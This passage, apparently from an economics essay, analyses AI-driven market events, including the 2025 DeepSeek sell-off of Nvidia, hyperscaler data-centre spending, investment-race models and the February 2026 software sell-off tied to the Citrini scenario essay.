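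The suddenness of Nvidia's fall is weaker evidence than it first appears that investors rushed to sell before others. If they were only slow to read the news, the price should have slid gradually as they caught up, and it did slip on the Friday. 24/7 Wall St. puts the loss over two trading days at about a fifth, which implies a fall of 3% or 4% before the weekend. The stock exchange then closed for two days, just when attention was spreading fastest, so everything investors read in that time affected the price at once. Nvidia opened on Monday already down about 12.5%, according to a MarketWatch story reposted as *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*.

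Slow reading also doesn't explain which shares fell. If investors believed AI would now need fewer chips, companies that sell computing equipment should have lost value and companies that buy it should have held up, which is roughly what happened. The table gives Taboga's figures for the DeepSeek sell-off and for the days around the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

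| | DeepSeek R1: close on 24 January to close on 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: close on 15 July to close on 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | not available | −35.1% |
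| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | not available | −17.1% |

Chipmakers lost most after the release of R1, which was far cheaper than its American rivals. Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best models but cost much more than R1 had, and Chinese companies selling similar models lost most after its release. Investors apparently responded to what was new about each model, although Taboga warns that other news, including an escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, also moved prices in July 2026. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, finds that American companies with the most to gain from using generative AI outperformed those with the least by 1.2% around DeepSeek's release.

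Real news might also have taken a week to affect prices for two reasons. DeepSeek was little known, so cautious investors would have waited for outsiders to test its claims, and Taboga notes that prices moved after the first analyses and figures on the app's use had circulated. Good news for chipmakers may also have masked the bad news about DeepSeek, since Meta and the Stargate data-centre project made large spending commitments in the week R1 came out. In *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value*, Li_Dan (2025) quotes the investment bank Jefferies, which thought DeepSeek had punctured the resulting "capex euphoria".

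But the pattern across companies can't show why investors sold. An investor who thought R1 was harmless to Nvidia but expected others to disagree would have sold the same shares.

That motive is central to the higher-order explanation, in which the facts mattered on Monday because everyone now knew that everyone else had noticed them. The app's ranking was public but contained almost no information about training costs, and an app needs more chips as it becomes more popular. But every owner of Nvidia shares could infer from the ranking that the other owners were probably thinking about DeepSeek. The ranking could therefore have given worried investors a common time to sell, like the uninformative events in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

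Some people suspected something of this kind at the time. *What crash?* (2025), a blog post written two days later by someone who had bought more Nvidia shares after R1 appeared, repeats the theory that insiders had sensed a crash coming and made it real by joining in. Thompson thought the details of DeepSeek's work mattered less than the reaction to them, and compared the episode to Huawei's 2023 launch of a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Specialists had known for a year that a Chinese company could make such chips, but Washington reacted only when the phone appeared. Officials there were not trying to sell before one another, though, so people can react late to old news without a higher-order motive.

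Nobody has shown that Nvidia's sellers were mainly thinking about other sellers. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% on the Tuesday, which resembles the buying back that follows a failed sell-off in the same model. But the rebound would look the same if bargain hunters had simply decided that Monday's sellers were wrong about chips. Analysts were already calling the reaction overdone on the Monday (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*).

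DeepSeek may not have caused the sell-off. In *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, published in Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee wrote that the week's delay before the sell-off made no sense to him. He suggested that someone had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12%, and neither company's shares fell sharply again after the announcement. Lee had no proof of a leak. A leak also doesn't easily explain why AMD, which relies on TSMC too, fell only 6%, or why American power companies that supply data centres sold off as well.

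If DeepSeek did cause the fall, the sell-off is evidence against the simplest view of markets, in which prices reflect public facts as soon as they appear. But a single event can't show how much higher-order beliefs contributed, because over the same weekend more investors read the facts, outsiders analysed them, and investors saw that others had noticed them too. Separating these effects would require many events with the same facts but different amounts of publicity, or records of what individual sellers knew and when they learnt it.

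The closest comparison is the release of V3 in December, when the same cost figure reached a small audience and no sell-off followed. But publicity was not the only difference, because R1 added an important fact, that a model anyone could download was competitive with o1. Selection is also a problem, since people study the DeepSeek weekend because prices crashed and pay much less attention to old facts that suddenly became famous without moving prices.

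### Does cheaper AI lower or raise demand for chips?

The sellers' first-order case assumed that AI use would not grow enough to offset the gains in efficiency, which many people immediately disputed. If a new method cuts the computing needed for each answer to a tenth, demand for chips to run AI models falls only if people ask for less than ten times as many answers. If use grows by more than that, the greater efficiency raises demand for chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

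Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the paradox in a late-night post that Thompson thought was almost certainly aimed at the market. Lee made a similar argument, noting that the cost of computing has plunged for 60 years while chipmakers have grown rapidly. Reasoning models strengthen this argument. They give better answers when they generate more tokens, so users may spend much of the saving on longer reasoning. AI companies can also use DeepSeek's methods on better chips to train stronger models, instead of training the same models for less.

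Thompson nevertheless thought that DeepSeek cast doubt on the most optimistic forecasts for Nvidia, at least in the near term. American AI companies had mostly dealt with technical limits by buying Nvidia's latest chips. DeepSeek had used weaker Nvidia chips, made for the Chinese market under American export controls, and compensated with clever engineering. If others could do the same, they might run models on cheaper chips from AMD. Cheaper AI could therefore increase demand for computing and still reduce Nvidia's profits, so the Jevons paradox alone does not justify Nvidia's share price.

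Chip buyers did not cut back. Microsoft and Meta kept to their spending plans when they reported earnings two days after the crash, and in early February Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases for 2025. Nvidia's sales came to $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the three months to April 2026. Taboga also reports that weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, grew about fourteenfold in the year after R1's release and more than a hundredfold in eighteen months. Some of that growth must come from developers joining OpenRouter, so it overstates the overall growth in AI use.

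Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice", which goes a little further than the evidence. Demand for chips rose while AI became more efficient, so the sellers' worst fear did not come true, but the figures don't show that efficiency caused the rise. Competition for customers would also have led companies to buy more chips, and they might have needed even more without DeepSeek's methods.

Nvidia's shares took until June to pass their price of 24 January. Undoing a 17% fall takes a rise of about 20%, so Tuesday's rebound left them well short. They made up most of the remaining loss by late February, but fell again in the spring when fears about tariffs hit the whole market. Reinicke reports in *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* that the shares were up 58% a year after the sell-off, and quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, calling the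 market's response a "massive overreaction".

The recovery is weaker evidence of an overreaction than it seems. An investor who saw a one-in-three chance that DeepSeek's methods would halve Nvidia's future profits should have valued the shares about 17% lower that Monday. Nvidia's later success would not make that judgement unreasonable, because the investor also saw a two-in-three chance that profits would hold up.

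## The data-centre spending of the largest technology companies

The biggest buyers of AI chips have roughly doubled their capital spending since the year of the DeepSeek sell-off. The table shows the totals, in billions of dollars, for the five American companies that build most AI data centres. The October forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of what the companies tell investors. All the other columns come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

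| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, earlier forecast | 2026, October forecast | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | not in the tally | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | | 1,090 |

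If Oracle's earlier forecast still holds, the five companies will spend about $800 billion in 2026. In July, the data firm FactSet gave a similar figure that included some leases and customers' advance payments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

The figures are only roughly comparable. They include Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. Microsoft's figure for 2025 covers the year to June, while its October forecast covers calendar 2026, so part of the apparent jump comes from the extra six months between the two periods. The table also leaves out many data centres that other companies build and rent to the five. Meta, for example, is paying only 20% of the cost of about $41 billion of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

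Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending at 0.6% of American GDP in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. (The companies also build abroad, so the percentages are approximate.)

Analysts had expected much slower growth. In late 2025 they forecast that growth in hyperscalers' spending would slow to 25% by the end of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs, which warned that such estimates had repeatedly been too low. In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

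### The fear of spending too little

Chief executives have said they would rather spend too much than too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher. Fitzgerald records that on 29 October 2026 Amazon's Andy Jassy granted that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said "that's not the world that we live in".

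Pichai argued partly that Alphabet could find other uses for spare data centres, a reason that doesn't depend on anyone else's beliefs. Suppose that a company loses 30 if it builds a data centre nobody needs yet, and loses 90 in missed business if it doesn't build one that customers want. Building is then worthwhile whenever the chance of demand is above 25%, so the company may build even when demand is unlikely.

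Goldman Sachs analysts put more weight on rivalry. A Fortune headline of 6 May 2026 quotes their view that "FOMO [fear of missing out] has proven a stronger incentive than poor stock performance". The analysts published their two reports in April, according to QOSHE's repost of the article, *FOMO has proven a stronger incentive than poor stock performance* (2026). The remark implies that companies kept building even when shareholders did not reward them for it. This is the analysts' interpretation, and executives might also have kept building because customers were asking for more capacity.

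Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who is sceptical about the economics of AI, said in an interview with the bank that companies at every level of the supply chain feared missing out. He thought they were afraid that AI would turn out to have profitable uses and that their competitors would find those uses first. He added that the fear might be justified.

Covello was describing a race for customers. The fear would involve higher-order beliefs only if executives took a rival's spending as a sign that the rival knew something they didn't, or if they spent to impress shareholders. Goldman's remark about poor stock performance counts against the second possibility.

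### What a simple contest predicts

Economists often describe such races with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Several firms compete for a prize worth V, such as the future profits of the AI market. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y,

expected profit = V × x / (x + Y) − x

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar. When all n firms are alike, this gives

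spending per firm = (n − 1)V / n²

Five firms therefore spend 16% of the prize each and 80% between them. With a prize of $1,000 billion, each spends $160 billion for a one-in-five chance of winning, and expects a profit of $40 billion. If they all halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each would expect a profit of $120 billion. But if only one firm halved its spending, its chance would fall to 11% and its expected profit to $31 billion. Two firms would spend half the prize between them, and ten firms would spend 90% of it.

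The contest model does not require higher-order beliefs, but it does not explain why companies would match each other's increases. A firm's best reply to total rival spending of Y is √(V × Y) − Y. If the firm expects its four rivals to spend $800 billion instead of $640 billion, its best reply falls from $160 billion to $94 billion, because spending more would raise its chance of winning by too little to justify the money. In this model, an executive who sees rivals spending more than expected should cut back.

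Firms spend more on the race when they fear losing existing business. Suppose each firm that fails to win also loses $300 billion of its existing business. Winning is then worth $1,300 billion more than losing, so each firm spends $208 billion and the five together spend $1,040 billion, more than the $1,000 billion prize. Each expects to be $248 billion worse off than if AI had never been invented, but still competes because staying out would leave it $300 billion worse off.

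Alphabet and Amazon both have businesses of this kind to defend. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, and that some investors fear AI is taking business from search. In September Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its online store. Muse lets customers shop without seeing the advertisements that earn Amazon much of its profit, according to Herrera (2026) in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*.

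### The BIS model of the race

In the simple contest, spending only decides who gets a fixed prize, so nearly all of it is waste from society's point of view. *The AI investment race* models a richer contest in which the technology also brings benefits, so some investment is worthwhile. Its conservative estimate puts investment at 1.5 times the efficient level, which would make a third of the spending excessive. Its higher estimate puts investment at about three times that level, which would make two-thirds excessive.

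These figures come from a calibration, in which an economist chooses a model's numbers to fit real data, in this case company accounts and disclosed deals. The model assumes that companies are racing, so the calibration can show how large the effect of a race would be, but not whether there is one. The model will also tend to attribute high spending to a race.

The firms in the model commit to spending before they know how productive AI will be. Moving early gives each firm a head start, so they rush to commit and borrow to do so. If AI turns out to be highly productive, revenue covers the commitments and the boom continues. If revenue is lower than expected, firms in trouble have to sell their chips and data centres. Only other AI companies want these, and they are short of money too, so prices fall a long way.

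Debt magnifies the loss from a fall in equipment prices. Suppose two companies each own equipment worth 100, and its price falls by 30%. If one company has debts of 20, its equity falls from 80 to 50. If the other has debts of 60, its equity falls from 40 to 10. Larger booms therefore end in deeper busts in the model, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely.

The BIS's *Progress and peril*, part of its 2026 annual report, attributes the race to a perception that only a few companies with the best technology will dominate the market. This is a first-order belief about how the AI industry works. If the market turned out to have room for many similar suppliers, each company would have less reason to rush.

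### Circular financing and contracted demand

In circular financing, a chipmaker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI company, which commits to buying the investor's chips or computing power for years. The BIS says that companies usually disclose little about the terms of these deals, and that some may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

Amazon and Anthropic have a deal of this kind. Herrera reports from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036, whether it uses them or not. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's money on these services, that would cover at most 30% of the promised amount. The rest must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

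If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and the value of its stake at the same time. Other suppliers would also lose expected revenue, because Anthropic has promised at least another $280 billion to companies including Microsoft and Alphabet. *The AI investment race* finds in a network analysis that trouble at one firm can spread through such links, especially when a few firms hold most of them.

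Circular deals also make orders less reliable as evidence of demand. An order from an independent customer shows that someone other than the supplier thinks the computing is worth paying for. When the supplier has funded the customer, part of the order reflects only the supplier's optimism.

Some of the demand for computing, though, comes from outside these deals. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Chittum quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood: "We still have demand that exceeds supply." A company that can't serve all its customers has a good reason to build more data centres, whatever its rivals are doing.

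Signed contracts support the same conclusion. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on the seven gigawatts of computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to take. Oracle, which has borrowed more for its AI build-out than any other hyperscaler, has an unusually large backlog of orders. Analysts at the broker Wedbush estimate that Oracle's capital spending is about 9% of its contracted future revenue, compared with an average of about 34% for similar companies (cited in Fortune, 2026). But customers can cancel some of these contracts.

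The hyperscalers have also made large commitments to their own suppliers. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Microsoft on leases it has signed that have not yet begun. These grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Such commitments show how confident the companies are, but they are not evidence that customers will pay, and they will make it harder for the companies to cut back if customers don't.

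Contracted demand is therefore some evidence against the idea that hyperscalers build only because others are building. But some of the largest customers are AI companies that depend on investors' money. If those investors invest mainly because they expect others to keep investing, higher-order beliefs could still be driving construction.

### Could the race bring too little investment?

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the BIS model, but about a different kind of investment, the development of AI models. It tracks sales of 358 model versions on the OpenRouter marketplace. A leading version's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% in a year. Newer versions from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share.

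Zhang and colleagues calculate that companies on balance invest too little in improving their models, although such rapid losses look like the result of a wasteful race. A company that improves its model takes revenue from rivals, and because it ignores their loss, it may invest too much. But it also ignores the benefit to customers, who get a better product without paying its full value, and this may lead it to invest too little. They estimate that the second effect is larger, with rivals losing about $3 for every $4 of unpaid benefit to customers.

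The ratio of three to four depends heavily on how Zhang and colleagues model demand. They use a standard formula in which each product's market share depends on its appeal relative to the alternatives, and they assume that companies set prices without looking ahead. Under these assumptions, the ratio follows from market shares alone. They also hold rivals' strategies fixed, so the calculation leaves out any extra spending by rivals in response to one company's improvement. Customers on OpenRouter also switch more readily than a large company with a long contract would.

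The two results can both be right, because Zhang and colleagues studied AI models, while most of the money in the BIS model goes into hardware. Companies could be building too many data centres and still be doing too little to improve the AI models that run in them. The BIS model also counts the damage from debt and fire sales, which Zhang and colleagues leave out. The main disagreement is over who gains from an extra dollar of investment. If customers receive most of the benefit, the spending can be good for society even if shareholders lose heavily.

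### How a share price becomes a building

A high share price lets a company raise money more cheaply by selling new shares. To raise $10 billion for a data centre, a company can sell 50 million new shares at $200 each, or 100 million at $100. At the higher price, the existing owners keep a larger percentage of the company.

Economists measure this incentive with Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a data centre costs 100 to build and the stock market values it at 130, q is 1.3, and each new data centre adds 30 to its owners' wealth on paper. Even owners who think the data centre is worth only 90 can profit from building it if they sell their shares before the price falls, as with Keynes's extravagant projects.

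Hyperscalers have relied on this channel less than most companies because they have paid for most of their data centres out of profits. But they have been spending less on buying back their own shares, according to a Goldman Sachs note of 7 May 2026 that the Miami Herald describes. A company that stops buying its own shares when they are expensive saves as much cash as it would raise by selling the same number of new shares at that price.

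The largest technology companies are also borrowing more, and a high share price helps them borrow only to the extent that lenders think it is justified. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin from January, found that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Share prices probably affect data-centre construction most at AI companies and smaller data-centre builders that have to sell shares to grow.

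### Caballero's model, step by step

In Caballero's model, a share price that is too high can leave the economy permanently richer. The first step is the link from prices to construction:

yearly growth of capital = ψ × log q − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly construction responds to the price, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10%, capital shrinks by 10% a year when q is 1. It stays level when q is 1.22 and grows by 15% a year when q is 1.65. (The numbers in this and the next examples are invented.)

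The second step is what the new capital does to saving. AI systems do work that people used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. In the model, the richer these owners are, the more they want to save, and their saving lowers the long-run interest rate:

long-run interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth, and ρ is the interest rate without that wish. If ρ is 5%, the interest rate is 4% when θW is 0.25 and 2.5% when θW is 1. A low interest rate makes it worthwhile to maintain a large stock of capital, even if each unit earns little.

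The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. One has scarce capital, high interest rates and hardly any AI, while the other has abundant capital, low interest rates and AI that does much of the work. A threshold separates them. Above it, the economy can keep growing towards the high-capital state even if no investor holds mistaken beliefs. Below it, investors who forecast correctly will value capital at a price that returns the economy to the low-capital state, because the saving that would justify a higher price does not exist yet.

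A mistake can carry the economy over the threshold. Suppose investors come to believe that capital earns an extra return, which in fact it does not. They bid up q, and firms build. The belief fades as disappointing evidence arrives:

belief after t years = initial belief / (1 + h × t)

Investors lose their belief in an extra return as they learn, and the number h measures how fast they learn. The belief needed to keep the economy moving towards the threshold also shrinks, because each new data centre brings the threshold nearer. The table shows an economy that starts with capital of 100 and has its threshold at 200. Investors first believe in an extra return of 8%. They take four years to lose half of this belief if they learn slowly (h = 0.25) and six months if they learn fast (h = 2). For simplicity, capital grows by 15% a year as long as the belief is strong enough, but in the full model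 the growth rate would vary with the belief.

| Years | Capital | Belief needed | Belief, slow learning | Belief, fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 115 | 3.4% | 6.4% | 2.7%, too weak |
| 2 | 132 | 2.7% | 5.3% | |
| 3 | 152 | 1.9% | 4.6% | |
| 4 | 175 | 1.0% | 4.0% | |
| 5 | 201 | none | 3.6% | |

Slow learners cross the threshold in the fifth year. Share prices still fall afterwards, because investors were wrong about the extra return, but prices stay high enough to justify keeping the data centres, and the economy moves on to the high state.

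With fast learning, the belief becomes too weak after about seven months, when capital has reached only 109. Share prices then drop at once to the low path. The data centres are still standing, but replacing everything that wears out is no longer profitable, so capital slowly shrinks back to where it began. The technology and the investors' mistake are the same in both cases, so whether the capital remains depends on the timing of the correction.

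A stronger initial belief does not always make up for fast learning. Owners must fund building from what they would otherwise consume, which limits how fast they can build. Above a certain speed of learning, no belief that the economy has the resources to act on will last long enough.

The owners also bear the losses when prices correct. In the model, workers' wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails, and they end up higher if it succeeds. This result depends on the assumption that AI never leaves each worker with less ordinary capital to work with. The model also leaves out the unemployment and bank failures that often follow a crash.

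After a failed boom, the data-centre buildings would remain, but most of the equipment would be obsolete within a few years. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

When firms rush to build, a bust becomes more likely in the BIS model, but in Caballero's model the economy becomes more likely to cross the threshold before investors lose faith. The results differ largely because the BIS model includes debt and fire sales, while Caballero's includes the effect of new capital on saving and interest rates. An actual boom could involve all of these.

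Investors in Caballero's model all hold the same belief, so the boom depends on a first-order mistake about the return on capital. A beauty contest among investors could also keep prices high while firms build, but the model doesn't include one.

### When companies and traders learn from each other

*Wall Street and Silicon Valley* (2023), by George-Marios Angeletos, Guido Lorenzoni and Alessandro Pavan, presents a model that depends on higher-order beliefs, unlike the BIS model and Caballero's. Nobody in the model knows what a new technology is worth, so traders look for clues in how much companies are investing. Companies know this, and they care about their share prices because some of their owners will sell. Each company's best decision therefore depends on how much it expects the others to invest.

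A simplified version shows how this magnifies mistakes. Suppose the technology is truly worth 100. All the companies have seen the same technical tests, which put its value at 130, and each has also done private research that is as reliable as the tests. The errors in the private research differ from company to company and average out to zero. Traders have seen only the companies' average spending.

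A company whose own research gives 100 estimates the value at 115, halfway between its research and the tests. If it cared only about the true value, it would spend 115. If it gives equal weight to the true value and the share price it expects, it also has to consider the other companies' spending. It knows the other companies have seen the tests too, and expects them to spend 125 on average. Traders will take that spending as a sign of the technology's value, so the company expects a share price of 125. It therefore spends 120, halfway between 115 and 125.

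If companies give the share price a weight of λ in their decisions, the tests receive a weight of 1 / (2 − λ):

| Weight on the share price (λ) | Weight on the shared tests | Average spending, and traders' valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 125 |

The shared tests are no more accurate than private research, but they are a better guide to what other companies will spend. This works like the beauty contest described by Allen and colleagues, except that it also affects how much companies build. Traders can't tell whether companies are spending because the technology is good or because the same tests misled them all. Traders pay a price based on the spending, and companies had spent more in the hope of getting that price. If the tests had been too pessimistic, the same reasoning would have led to too little spending.

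Everyone in this model is rational, though their behaviour might well look exuberant to an outsider. Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan also show that a government could improve outcomes by changing companies' incentives to respond to share prices, even if it knows no more about the technology than the market does.

The model fits some AI companies better than others. An AI start-up that is about to sell shares has strong reasons to care how traders interpret its spending. Amazon and Alphabet don't have to sell shares to pay for a data centre, although their executives usually own many shares. The effect would also be weaker if traders had good information of their own, such as figures on how many businesses pay for AI.

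Share-price reactions to surprise spending announcements could help distinguish the models. If traders learn about AI from companies' spending, an unexpectedly large plan by one company should raise the share prices of other companies that stand to profit from AI. In a pure race, such a plan should lower the share prices of the company's direct rivals. In Caballero's model, it should have no effect beyond what it reveals about returns, because everyone has the same information and beliefs.

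Traders showed little sign in October 2026 of treating a company's high spending as good news about that company. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because of delays at outside suppliers, and its shares rose about 4%. Alphabet and Amazon kept their forecasts and said they would spend much more in 2027, and their shares fell almost 13% and about 7%, respectively. But Chittum also reports that Microsoft's revenue and profit beat expectations while Alphabet's and Amazon's fell short, which could explain the difference on its own. Traders may also think that a company is spending too much for its own good and still treat the industry's total spending as proof that AI is valuable.

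## The Citrini report and the software sell-off of February 2026

Investors who expect AI to be very capable will sometimes pay less for shares. On Monday 23 February 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and software shares fell much further, as investors worried that AI would take over the business of the companies they owned. Many commentators blamed an essay that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, had published online the day before. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". But software shares had been falling for months, and the essay contained no new measurements of AI's capabilities.

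### What the report imagined

James van Geelen founded Citrini in 2023, and it became the leading finance newsletter on Substack after spotting promising investments in AI and weight-loss drugs early. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), based on an idea from the investor Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction", and the writers end by saying they are certain that some of it won't happen.

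The report's scenario starts with coding agents that let a company copy much of a business software product in weeks. One buyer gets a 30% discount by threatening to do so. Software companies that charge per user also lose revenue whenever their customers lay off staff. The software companies respond by cutting their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

AI agents then begin to shop on people's behalf. Many customers stick with one delivery app or insurer out of habit, but an agent compares all the alternatives every time. Agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. This hurts Mastercard, American Express and the banks that issue cards.

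Next, people who lose their salaries spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver, and thousands of people like her push down wages in the jobs they move into. Because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3% or 4%.

Weak sales would normally slow investment, but in the story AI spending keeps growing because it replaces payroll. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its combined spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The extra AI spending funds better AI, which leads to more layoffs.

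Finally, the losses reach lenders. Investment funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions, and life insurers hold many of the loans. Homeowners with excellent credit records then start to miss payments, which raises doubts about America's $13 trillion of mortgages. A full mortgage crisis has not arrived by June 2028, but the Citrini report projects that one would make share prices fall about as far as they did after 2007, when they lost 57%.

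Ruohang Feng, who translated and adapted the essay as Citrini and Shah's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), wrote that it had reportedly drawn more than twenty million views on X in a day. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, shared it on X with the comment "And you think I'm bearish", according to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a more hopeful counter-scenario.

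### Software shares were already falling

The S&P 500's software and services index peaked in October 2025. By mid-February it had lost about $2 trillion in value, half of it in the previous two weeks, according to Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate* (2026). *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (Chessum, 2026) shows that the share of the sector's stock out on loan, a sign that short sellers were betting on a fall, had been rising since September, before the index peaked.

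Most commentators blamed the worst of the fall on Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. On Friday 30 January, it released plug-ins that adapt its office assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law, finance and marketing (Zahn, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, 2026). The following Tuesday, software, financial services and asset management shares lost $285 billion, and traders pointed to Anthropic's website as the reason (*Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market*, 2026). Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had their worst day ever that week. Days later, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

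The plug-ins were a modest product. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, write that the announcement of the legal tool ran to four paragraphs and that few people considered the tool a breakthrough in itself. Investors were worried about what might come next, after a year in which Anthropic's coding tools had changed how people write software. The plug-ins also can't have started the decline. Singh and Ahmed of Reuters reported on 5 February that software shares had fallen for seven trading days in a row, so the decline began two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins.

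| Date in 2026 | What commentators blamed | Market | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Anthropic's plug-ins | Software shares −6% | |
| 5 February | Spreading fear of AI tools | Software shares −4.6% | ServiceNow −7.6%, Microsoft −5% |
| 12 February | Fear of AI competition | S&P 500 −1.6% | AppLovin −19.7% |
| 23 February | Citrini essay, tariffs, another Anthropic announcement | S&P 500 −1.0%, software shares −4.7% | IBM −13.1%, Datadog −11.3% |

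(The software figures come from three different baskets of shares, so they are only roughly comparable.)

The S&P 500 fell more on 12 February, without a viral essay to explain the drop, than on the day after Citrini published its report. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that AppLovin, an advertising software company, lost a fifth of its value that day despite better profits than analysts expected. The Citrini report refers to the "Q1 2026 software crash" as part of the background to its story.

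### What fell on 23 February

The essay doesn't mention IBM or Datadog, the two companies that appeared most often in news reports. Many of the day's other large falls also had competing explanations. The table is based mainly on the market summary *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026), and the figures for Visa and Mastercard come from Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

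| Company | Change | Named in the essay? | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | No | Anthropic's announcement about COBOL |
| Datadog (software) | −11.3% | No | Software shares were already falling |
| KKR (private equity and lending) | −8.9% | Yes | A rival, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals |
| Capital One (credit cards) | −8.8% | Yes | None prominent |
| American Express | −7.2% | Yes | None prominent |
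| Williams-Sonoma (home goods) | −6.0% | No | Higher tariffs |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | Yes | None prominent |
| Visa | −4.5% | Yes | None prominent |

IBM's shares fell after news that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still use. IBM earns money from keeping such systems running.

Tariffs were the other big story. President Trump had said on the Saturday that a new temporary tariff on imports would be 15%, not the 10% announced a day earlier. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026), based on an agency report, attributes the day's fall to tariffs and continued selling of companies likely to lose out from AI. It doesn't mention Citrini.

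The card companies are the best evidence that the essay moved prices. The essay explained in detail how AI agents would avoid card fees, and card shares fell sharply the next day. Tariffs are an unlikely reason to sell Visa, and earlier AI scares had hit software, insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics companies, but not card networks.

### A new argument, a shared prompt or a coincidence?

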